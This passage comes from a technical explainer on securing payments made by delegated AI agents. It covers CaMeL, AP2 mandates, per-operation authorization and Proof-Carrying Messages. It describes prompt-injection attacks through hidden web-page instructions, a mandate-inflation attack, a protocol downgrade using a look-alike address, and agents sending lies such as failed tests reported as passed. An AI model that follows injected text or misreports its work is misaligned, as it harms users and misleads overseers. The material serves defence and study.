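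If anyone changes the payee after step 5, the hashes no longer match. The reservation and the single-use credential come from *Provable Authority*, in which Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, ChainIT, sells. In that system, an agent's ordinary login lets it propose payments but not make them.

Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision should draw on two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the content behind the proposed action came from. The steps above use only the first record, so they would allow a €240 payment prompted by a malicious web page.

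The location of the enforcement point matters as much as its rules. If it is inside the booking agent's software, it checks the model's calls, but a thief who has copied a bearer token can avoid it by calling the payment service directly. One at the payment service checks every caller. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that sit between these two, such as ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines the processes of MCP servers. These systems can block actions that never appear as a tool call in the agent's framework.

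### Authorization at each operation

Per-task scopes fix an agent's permissions in advance. Operation-time authorization checks each call as the agent makes it, so the decision can depend on the values in the call and what has happened since the task began.

Several systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey check an agent's actions outside the model before they are carried out. Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against a set of rules, and requires approval before anyone changes the rules to allow more. ToolFence also checks where sensitive values came from and whether the call is within a budget. ZTAC guards against changes between the check and the action. For example, an attacker might wait until the agent has permission to overwrite a file called `itinerary`, then make that name point to a different file. ZTAC identifies the actual file before the decision, and checks again at the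 moment of use that the operation reaches the same one.

An agent can also acquire new powers during a task. Say the booking agent pays €10 for a fare-alert service and receives an API key. The price, payee and receipt are all correct, but the key also lets its holder change existing bookings. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that checks on the purchase can't detect this, because an identical purchase could have returned a harmless key. They divide an acquisition into six steps:

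1. The agent proposes the purchase.
2. The system reserves the money or other resources for it.
3. The system sends the order.
4. The returned key goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. The system asks the provider what the key actually permits.
6. A new decision determines whether the agent may use the key, given everything else it already has.

The last step allows rules about combinations, which might let an agent hold a key for reading private data or a key for publishing, but never both. It also covers free things. If the rules allow one helper agent, they should stop an agent from using four aliases to register four free helpers. A refund is treated separately from access because the provider may return the €10 and leave the key working.

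Each later use of the key needs a single-use permit, which the system checks again when the action takes effect. This would stop a payment that an intruder had scheduled before the operator revoked the authority.

Zhu and Wang's reference implementation accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test that could start real software containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization. Zhu and Wang wrote the unsafe cases themselves, so these results show that the implementation follows its rules, not that the rules cover every attack. The guarantees hold only if every action passes through the system and every provider accurately reports what a key permits. None of the 32 items Zhu and Wang examined from five outside sources supplied all the information the final decision needs. If information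 is missing and the system can't assume a safe worst case, it refuses the resource, so some honest tasks would fail.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Operation-time rules limit what a misled agent can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains how it builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to use two models:

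- The **privileged model** reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads web pages or emails.
- The **quarantined model** reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it. It can't call any tools.

An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. For Ana's flight, the plan might be:

```
page   = fetch("https://air.example.com/lisbon")
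flight = extract(page, "price and payee of the 9:40 flight")
pay(payee=flight.payee, amount=flight.price)
```

Suppose the page contains hidden instructions for the agent to email Ana's passport number to a stranger. The plan has no step that sends email, and the quarantined model can't add one. The hidden instructions can change only the values that the quarantined model extracts.

That is still dangerous because one of those values is the payee, and Willison's two models alone wouldn't prevent an attacker from changing it. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A policy might require the payee to come from Ana or from a list of known airlines, and the interpreter would then block the payment above.

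The check would block the payment even if the page were accurate, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. A better plan would take the payee from the list and only the price from the page, with an upper limit on the price. An attacker could still raise the price to that limit or falsely report that the 9:40 is full.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo and completed tasks about as well as comparable agents. That is a good result for a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But CaMeL relies on a division between a genuine user and data that may contain an attack, and AgentDojo's tests are set up the same way.

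*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) finds a weakness in the choice of Python, because some of the language's features, such as the way errors redirect a program, make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. For instance, an attacker who can see whether a plan stopped with an error may learn something about a value the plan was supposed to protect. The paper proposes building the labels into the language's type system so that software can check them before the plan runs. *CaMeLoT* also aims to verify plans in advance, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events.

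Delegation creates a different problem because the booking agent's "user" is the planning agent. The booking agent's privileged model would treat the planning agent's task message as the trusted request. If an intruder uses a stolen key to send that message, the privileged model will write a plan for the intruder, and the interpreter will protect that plan from interference. The booking agent could avoid this by treating the task message as untrusted data too, but it would then need a trustworthy statement of what Ana wants from somewhere else.

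### Signed mandates and the Agent Payments Protocol

A mandate is a signed statement of what a user has authorised. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in 2025 to let agents make purchases with such mandates. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds the product and assembles the order.
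- The **merchant** sells it.
- The **credential provider** supplies the payment credential.
- The **merchant's payment processor** takes the payment.
- The **trusted surface** is a screen where the user reads and approves the mandate. No language model may run it.

Any of the other roles may use a language model, but they must carry out all the protocol's checks in ordinary code.

If the booking agent acts as the shopping agent and Ana is at her phone, Example Air first signs the order for the 9:40 flight at €240. The trusted surface shows Ana the order, and her approval produces two signed mandates: a checkout mandate, which goes to the airline, and a payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider. Both contain a hash of the airline's signed order, so nobody can attach them to a different order. The credential provider then issues a payment credential for this order only.

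Ana may also want the agent to buy the ticket while she sleeps. In that case she approves an *open* mandate, which sets limits instead of naming an order. A simplified one might be:

```
{
  "type": "open payment mandate",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "max": 24000, "currency": "EUR"},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["Example Air"]}
  ],
  "cnf": "BOOKING-AGENT-PUBLIC-KEY",
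  "exp": 1796463000
}
```

The maximum is in cents, and the mandate expires at 09:30. When the agent finds a ticket, it uses its own key to sign a *closed* mandate for that order, then sends both the open and closed mandates. The credential provider checks the agent's signature against the key in the open mandate, and the payment against Ana's limits. A thief who copies the open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

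AP2 doesn't yet cover one agent passing a mandate to another, so the planning agent couldn't hand its mandate to the booking agent. Ana would have to approve a mandate for the booking agent directly.

### Using a mandate only once

A shopping agent shouldn't be able to use a mandate for one ticket to buy five. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. It is odd to rely on the agent to follow this rule, because the same specification treats it as a potential attacker. A thief with the agent's key would ignore the rule.

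*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) assigns the checks before an action to the services that verify mandates. Its security requirements allow each closed mandate to be used only once. An open mandate may support several purchases only if its terms allow repetition and the total remains within its budget.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, built a verifier of this kind for the first version of AP2. It performs two checks in addition to the usual ones on signature and expiry. First, each mandate contains a hash of its intended context:

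H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The symbol ‖ means joining the values. The verifier recomputes the hash from the actual request, so a mandate for Example Air fails at another merchant. Each mandate also has a unique number. The verifier looks up the number and marks it as used in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together can't both succeed. It can delete the number once the mandate has expired.

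In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks. The new verifier stopped all of them without refusing any legitimate request, and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. Removing either of its two checks let some attacks through. The attacks were reused and redirected mandates, which those checks are designed to catch, so the perfect score is less informative than the low delay.

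Single use also stops an honest agent from paying twice when it retries after losing a reply.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

A mandate protects Ana's limits after she signs them. Aviv and colleagues show how an attacker can influence the limits beforehand. In their example, a user asks for one camera for no more than $50:

1. An update to the shopping agent's prompt lets its consent checker accept higher limits when the context seems to justify them.
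2. The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80.
3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
4. The agent prepares an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.
5. The trusted surface presents the extra $30 as headroom for the checkout, and the user approves.
6. The merchant charges $80.

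Every signature is valid, and the trusted surface hid nothing. Aviv and colleagues propose that the trusted surface compare the maximum with the user's own limit and refuse to sign if the maximum is higher. They also propose that it show the exact figure and a clear notice when the payee is unrestricted. For the comparison to work, the trusted surface must receive the $50 limit directly from the user, because the misled agent could otherwise supply a false one.

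This was one of five demonstrations on a test system that Aviv and colleagues built because no complete public AP2 deployment existed. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high risk. In another demonstration, an attacker gives the agent a look-alike protocol address, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The agent then falls back to the first version of AP2 and loses the newer protections against reuse.

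### Proof-Carrying Messages

A mandate shows what Ana allowed, but the booking agent may also need to know what has happened. The planning agent might report that it checked her calendar, or that a colleague approved the cost. A signature on that message proves only who sent it, so if the planning agent has been misled, its false report will still carry a valid signature.

In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages. A separate service, the attesting signer, records the agent's tool calls and people's approvals in a log that the agent can't edit. The agent never holds the signing key. When it makes a claim in a message, it attaches the relevant records.

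The log is a Merkle tree. The signer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs that hash. To prove that a record is in the log, the sender provides the neighbouring hashes on the path from the record to the top, and the receiver can check everything offline. In a log of a million records, each proof needs 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

Each claim gets one of three results:

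- **Proven** means that a record from someone other than the agent supports the claim.
- **Unproven** means that the evidence is missing or inconclusive, or that the agent itself reported it.
- **Failed** means that the claim is malformed, or that the evidence is invalid or doesn't support it.

The rules have to be strict because agents choose the names of their own calls. An agent could name a harmless calendar lookup `pay-240-approved`, ask Ana to approve it, and then cite her approval as permission to spend €240. PCM therefore requires three linked records: the approval, the request Ana answered, and the operation that request referred to. The receiver can also require proof that the approval covers the current request.

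Ghosh tested this with 926 messages from real runs, 712 of them lies. The lies included forged records, failed tests reported as passed, and widened permissions.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary A2A | 712 |
| Signed web requests, with protection against reuse | 682 |
| AP2 mandates | 504 |
| AP2 mandates, signed requests and a public log of records | 365 |
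| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 of the other lies and marked 76 as unproven. The ten it accepted all relied on outdated evidence, such as a passing software test recorded before a code change made the test fail. Similarly, PCM could prove that Ana approved the trip at 09:00, but not that she hasn't changed her mind since. It can't revoke a permission early, so permissions last at most 24 hours. A receiver can reduce the risk by refusing old evidence.

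The comparison is harsh on AP2, which was not designed to verify reports about tests or files. Ghosh also modelled the other protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. The figure for PCM is probably optimistic, because Ghosh chose the types of lies and used the first results to repair the protocol. Before the repairs, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Some of these used a person's approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50.

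PCM places a modest burden on honest senders. It fully accepted 69 of 83 honest messages, marked 12 as unproven because they didn't include a claim that the approval covered the request, and wrongly rejected two. Checking a message takes about a millisecond. The sender may have to wait about a second for the signer to publish a new top hash, which hardly matters for booking a trip.

### Three attacks on each kind of check

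The table compares how the four approaches handle a copied bearer token, a copied signing key, and a rightful agent that an attacker has misled.

| Check | Stolen bearer token | Stolen signing key | Misled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization at each operation | Blocks calls outside the rules, if the enforcement point is at the service | With the agent's key, the rules still apply; with the enforcing service's key, the thief can approve anything | Blocks calls outside the rules |
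| CaMeL | No protection at other services; a forged task may become the trusted request | No protection, for the same reasons | Stops untrusted text from adding steps, but some values may be false |
| Single-use AP2 mandates | A payment credential works only for its own order | With the agent's key, purchases within open mandates; with Ana's key, any purchase | Purchases within the limits Ana signed |
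| PCM | A copied token alone can't get a message signed as the agent | With the log key, the thief can forge messages, permissions and evidence | The agent can't prove a false approval, but can request anything it has permission for |

A thief who steals the booking agent's key can act only within limits that someone else set and signed, whereas one who steals Ana's key or the signer's key can write new limits. It therefore makes sense to keep Ana's key on her phone and the signer's key on a separate machine, so that an intruder on the agent's server can't copy either.

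The PCM entry for bearer tokens assumes that the agent proves its identity to the signer with a certificate, as in mutual TLS. An intruder who controls the agent's machine could still ask the signer to sign messages as the agent. The signer would refuse only after an operator suspended the agent's session.

The approaches also work well together. CaMeL could stop a web page from redirecting the planning agent, a mandate could limit what the booking agent spends, and an enforcement point at the payment service could reject a thief who bypasses both agents.

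### Who writes the rules

All of these checks depend on rules that somebody has to write, and a wrong rule consistently gives wrong answers. Zhou and Zhang describe several attempts to reduce this work. ShieldAgent extracts rules from existing policy documents, GuardAgent has a model write the checking code, and Conseca derives a policy from trusted context. In each case, the resulting rules or code may not match what the organisation meant. An attacker who can't influence the trusted text can't plant a rule, but the model can still misread "flights under €300" as a limit on each ticket when the company meant the whole trip.

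An operator can at least test a fixed rule before relying on it, for example by running last month's payments through it to see how many legitimate ones it blocks. In the camera example, the consent rule was in a prompt instead. A small change in wording weakened it, and no signature or payment check detected the change. Aviv and colleagues recommend keeping the consent rule in versioned code outside the model.

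Software can find some of the gaps. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that examines an AP2 system's code, compares the rules of its different roles and tries some attacks. It found all six applicable threats in one test system but only three of five in another, where several agents shared the work, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the rules are complete.

### Asking people without wearing them out

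When the rules don't clearly allow or forbid an action, the decision point can send Ana an approval request, for instance through a backchannel to her phone. Each request takes time, and too many lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them.

Sending an approver fewer requests may catch more attacks. Suppose an approver who receives 50 requests a day notices 30% of the bad ones. If software forwards only the five it rates riskiest, and those include 70% of the bad requests, the approver might read them carefully and notice 90% of the bad ones among them. That would catch 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of all the bad requests, up from 30%. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how well the software identifies risky requests, because nobody reviews the other 45.

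The systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey reduce approval requests in different ways. Prudentia gives the agent the rules during planning so the agent can choose a route that needs fewer approvals. Janus applies the user's saved rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that may consult the user. AP2's open mandates replace a series of approvals with one, but a mistake in that approval affects every purchase it covers.

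These methods reduce the number of requests, but whether people read the remaining ones depends on human attention. A convincing test would mix harmful requests with ordinary ones over several weeks and count how many real users refuse the harmful ones.

The check also has to cover the content of a request, because an approval for "travel expenses" could cover almost anything. SUDP, another system in the survey, ties each approval to a description of one operation, and a separate service that holds the credentials carries out only that operation. Blackburn and colleagues give an example from ordinary banking, in which two people approve a payment on a screen, but the file the bank later receives doesn't match what the screen showed. Including a hash of the exact payment in the approval prevents this, provided the screen shows the same payment.

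### Permitted actions that help an attacker

An intruder with the planning agent's key could ask for a €240 ticket from Example Air in the intruder's own name. Ana's limits allow that amount and payee, so the payment service has no reason to refuse. Ghosh acknowledges the same limitation in PCM, where a misled agent can still request anything its permissions allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email, where an attacker can send private data in a plausible message.

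More detailed rules help here. Ana's mandate could name the passenger, and an email rule could check where the content came from and who may receive it. Rules about combinations can block two actions that are harmless separately, such as reading private mail and then posting in public. But each extra rule also blocks some legitimate work. If the mandate names Ana as the only passenger, the agent can't add her daughter to the booking without asking Ana again.

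If a thief takes actions that are still permitted, the rules can only limit the loss. A single-use mandate for €240 puts at most €240 at risk, and one that allows five such purchases puts €1,200 at risk. This helps when detection takes days, as it did in the Drift theft, because the thief runs out of permitted actions before anyone notices.

### The enforcing service as a target

Moving decisions out of the model gives attackers a new target. Zhu and Wang assume that nobody has compromised their monitor, and Lan and colleagues compare a compromise of their verifier to a compromise of the payment system. PCM has the same weakness, and using one key for messages, permissions and evidence makes it worse. Ghosh plans to separate the keys in a later version. Independent witnesses can already countersign the log's top hash, which makes a rewritten history easier to detect, but they don't countersign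 messages or permissions.

Ghosh replies that the signer has only a few functions and can run on a separate machine, so it's easier to protect than an agent that reads arbitrary web pages. That seems right, since a text message can't make a signature check accept a bad signature. This design doesn't protect the service from stolen administrator passwords or ordinary programming errors.

Dividing the checks among several companies also limits the damage. Under AP2, the merchant checks the order and the credential provider checks the payment, so an intruder at one still has to get past the other. But a service that many companies share can remove this protection. In another of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a credential provider serves several merchants and stores all their payment tokens together, without recording which merchant each token belongs to. A small merchant submits transaction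 references through its own valid connection until the provider returns a token belonging to a rival's customer. The provider's log shows only that the platform issued a token. To prevent this, the provider has to store the merchant's identity with each token and compare it with the caller's on every request.
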